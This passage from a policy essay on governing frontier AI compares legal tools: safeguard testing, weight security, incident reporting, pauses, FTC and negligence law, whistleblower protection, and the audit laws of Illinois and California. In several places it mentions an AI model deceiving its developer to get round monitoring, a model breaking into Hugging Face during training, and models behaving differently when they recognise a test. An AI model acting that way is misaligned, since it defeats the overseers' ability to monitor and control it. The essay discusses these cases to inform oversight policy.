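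Deciding how strong the filters must be is harder. After months of research, Karnofsky was still unsure how much risk Anthropic's models posed, so any legal threshold would be partly arbitrary. A law could require a model with dangerous knowledge of biology to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack before release. Companies could choose to meet that requirement by filtering answers, removing some material from the training data, or using another method. Officials would have to raise the number of hours as attackers improved. The rule should cover every frontier company, because a determined attacker will look for the model with the weakest filters.

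Companies already have a reason to keep their model weights from competitors, so they pay for some security voluntarily. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more and could take years. Theft does severe harm that can't be undone, which is a reason to require full protection immediately. But a company that can't provide that protection could comply only by stopping training of such models, so a security rule can force a pause that legislators didn't intend.

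Security is also hard to verify, because companies can't safely publish their defences. Inspectors with security clearance could check the defences in confidence, and hired attackers could try to steal a dummy file the size of a real model. For now, a law could require the steps companies already know how to take, such as restricting who can access the weights and limiting how fast data can leave. It could also set a deadline for protecting the weights against attacks by states, and require an official review if the deadline was near and no company had met it.

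### Incident reports and pauses

A company that reports an incident suffers the embarrassment, while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. One report can also expose similar faults elsewhere, as OpenAI's report did at Anthropic. The burden is small and legislators already know how to write a reporting rule, so incident reporting is the easiest of the four measures to require.

Illinois passed such a rule in 2026. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the definition of an incident is narrow, at least in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act. Under that text, stolen weights or loss of control over a model count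 only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines on the same scale as California's SB 53. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. Under that text, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it came under the clause on deception. A better definition would include any unauthorised entry into an outside system, because near misses provide warning with the least harm. Officials would still have trouble detecting a company that kept quiet, and would depend on victims, auditors who can read the company's logs, and employees willing to speak.

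Pausing training costs companies the most money and could prevent the worst harm. Outsiders with access to a company's computers can confirm that a training run has stopped, but it is harder for them to agree on when it should stop or may resume. In the summer of 2026, METR and Anthropic could not say for certain whether AI progress had accelerated past Anthropic's threshold. A law with a fixed trigger for pausing might stop harmless work or miss a dangerous run.

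Legislators could instead let a public authority order a pause in a particular case, with a fast appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a power of this kind. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for an agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk, and compared it to the regulator that inspects aircraft. An official could use such a power to punish a company that had displeased the president, but published criteria and a time limit on each order would make that harder.

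Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outsiders can easily see a delayed release, but delaying release does nothing about a model that breaks out during training, as OpenAI's did.

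### How the three views would weigh the tests

Critics who want binding rules give most weight to the cost gap and to irreversible harm. Many would reverse the fourth test and say that if nobody knows how to make a model safe, the company should have to prove safety before it continues. That argument is strong for biological safeguards, which a company can test. For training in general, requiring proof that nobody can yet supply would stop frontier development, which only some of these critics want.

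People who want voluntary measures alongside law would have companies try out a safeguard and measure what it achieves before the law requires it. But the company running the trial also decides how hard to try, and it may never discover that an expensive safeguard is practical because it has little wish to find out. A legal deadline, with an outside review when it arrives, would reduce the temptation to hold back.

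Supporters of self-regulation would dispute the size of the cost gap. Sacks, for instance, thinks liability and unhappy customers already make a careless company pay. They would also argue against legislating while the right standard is unknown. Their view works reasonably well for an agent that deletes a customer's files, but badly for an engineered epidemic, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and damages can't bring back the dead. They should find incident reporting the hardest measure to oppose, since it doesn't delay any model and it helps the courts they rely on.

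### Deception and negligence

The law has some general tools that fall between a bare promise and a detailed technical rule, and they don't require officials to know how a model works. The FTC, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers. A statement or omission counts as deceptive under the FTC's 1983 policy statement only if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose.

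Suppose a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without that testing. The FTC would have a good case if customers cared about the testing, but a business buying a coding assistant may not have chosen it for its protections against biological weapons.

A company that openly withdraws a promise is even harder to punish. Google said in 2018, after staff protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it officially dropped the commitment in 2025. Customers who bought its products after that can hardly claim that the old promise was misleading. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

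Negligence law protects strangers as well as customers. An injured person must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Wildeford summarises a paper by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that applies negligence law to AI. A developer might be liable, for example, if its carelessness let its model create a destructive computer worm or pursue a goal in a harmful way.

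In a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *H*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *H* is the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The expected saving is $50 million, so a company that leaves out the safeguard is negligent. The calculation includes damage to everyone, and so can close the gap between a company's cost and its own benefit. But courts rarely have such neat numbers, least of all for a disaster that has never happened.

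Courts also look at what similar companies do, but they can rule that the usual practice isn't careful enough. In 1932 Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. An AI developer can't be sure of escaping liability just because its rivals lack a safeguard too. A victim still has to prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm, which will be difficult if a terrorist also used other models and library books.

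### Protection for people who speak up

Employees may know about a broken promise long before a regulator does. Illinois forbids companies to punish them for reporting certain dangers and violations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process, update the reporting employee monthly, and send officers and directors a quarterly summary. The law firm considers these protections stronger than California's. New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions.

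The protection in the engrossed Illinois text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the weights unguarded might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The AI act's clause protects only reports made to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it wouldn't cover a conversation with an outside evaluator. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. Adding qualified evaluators to the list of protected recipients would make those interviews safer for staff.

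### Audits and embedded evaluators

Three state laws from 2026 deal with outside auditors. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI have done about the embedded evaluators they promised in September.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What it may see | To whom it reports | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | The attorney general can sue over a violation |
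| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a check by a state-designated organisation | Whatever the two agree | The client, with a yearly account of its methods to the state | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | Whatever the client or another law allows | The client | Nothing automatic, but an auditor who misbehaves can lose its registration |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what its risk staff see | Anthropic and the public | Publicity, and Anthropic decides what to do |
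| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Less than its employees see | OpenAI, whose board committee should receive auditors' findings under the White House accord | No outside power to act |

Illinois has the strongest arrangement because it requires an audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and must report whether the company substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company has 30 days to publish the report. Only the attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

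The engrossed bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to offend the client. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes, which protects secrets but slows careful work. State officials receive a redacted report, so they might not see the passage that would persuade them to sue. They could better judge whether to sue if the law gave them the full report in confidence.

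The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the act and followed its own framework. If the framework's safeguards are weak, the company can pass by applying them. Audits of chemical companies had much the same fault. Legislators could correct it in the Illinois act by adding tests of results.

California has done more to regulate auditors than to require audits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text of the state's first such law, signed on 9 September. The law requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and lets it suspend or remove those with conflicts of interest or poor security. Developers don't have to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

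From January 2029, the companion law requires anyone selling certain AI audits to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors can't take a job with a client while working on its audit, and the state can refer auditors who break the rules to the attorney general. An AI developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires this. Doing so would combine California's check on auditors with Illinois's requirement to be audited.

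None of these audit duties applies in 2027, so most outside checking will depend on voluntary agreements for at least another year. Embedded evaluators can also see things that a yearly audit may miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in did happen before any public release.

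Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and that METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, and OpenAI has not yet offered access at METR's level.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike the evaluators in his arrangement, bank supervisors answer to a regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could let a regulator assign them and pay them from a charge on all developers. Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of running its act, so a shared fund would not be very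 new.

Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder. According to a California Assembly analysis, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned the state's legislators in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. If every developer needs an auditor by the same date, some will hire people who can inspect paperwork but not a model. Legislators could first require audits only of the few largest companies, then extend the requirement as more auditors gain experience.

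### Companies that promise less

California and Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to put less in the framework. Suppose a promise earns a company *R* in reputation, the company has a chance *q* of failing to keep it, and failure costs *F*. If nothing else matters to the company, it will make the promise when

*R* > *q* × *F*.

Let *R* be 2. If failure costs 3, the company will make both an easy promise with a 5% chance of failure and an ambitious one with a 40% chance, because the expected costs, 0.15 and 1.2, are below *R*. If the law raises the cost of failure to 10, the expected costs rise to 0.5 and 4, so the company keeps the easy promise and drops the ambitious one. Bigger fines therefore lead companies to drop ambitious goals first, although those may be the ones that make staff work hardest.

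The most direct remedy is for the law to set minimum contents, so that a company can't avoid a fine by leaving out an important safeguard. This works only where somebody knows what the minimum should be. The law could set a minimum for incident reporting now, but it would be premature to set one for the exact conditions of a pause.

Another option is to punish dishonesty more heavily than failure. The engrossed Illinois bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company that missed a difficult goal and promptly admitted it faced only a light penalty, it would still be willing to set another. But companies might make grand promises and accept the light penalty each time they failed. Regulators could limit this by punishing repeated failures more severely.

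Companies can also keep their aspirations in a separate document from their enforceable duties, as Anthropic does. The law could require a notice period before a company weakens an enforceable promise. This would give staff, customers and officials time to object, but a determined company could still go ahead once the period ended.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A legal minimum can also discourage companies from doing more. A manager who has paid for everything the law requires may struggle to justify spending more, particularly if a rival has stopped at the minimum. Buyers who see that both companies passed an audit may assume they are equally safe.

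One approach is to set two standards. An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a basic standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law doesn't include this division. An advanced standard would help only if meeting it brought the company something, such as government contracts or cheaper insurance. Companies would also press officials to make it easy to meet.

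Companies have another reason to exceed the minimum if they can still be sued for negligence. SB 813 treats a passed audit as "relevant" but "not conclusive" evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The engrossed Illinois text also leaves duties under other laws in place. A company that knows of a serious danger therefore can't rely on its audit certificate as a complete defence, though the certificate may still make a jury more sympathetic.

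Amodei hopes competition for staff will keep raising standards. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also thinks Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate, so every company could match it and still fall short of what safety requires.

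Officials can raise the minimum as practice improves. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly, and from January 2029 the Illinois agency must send the legislature a yearly report that may recommend changes. Both provisions are sensible, but the Illinois agency's recommendations have no force until the legislature passes them.
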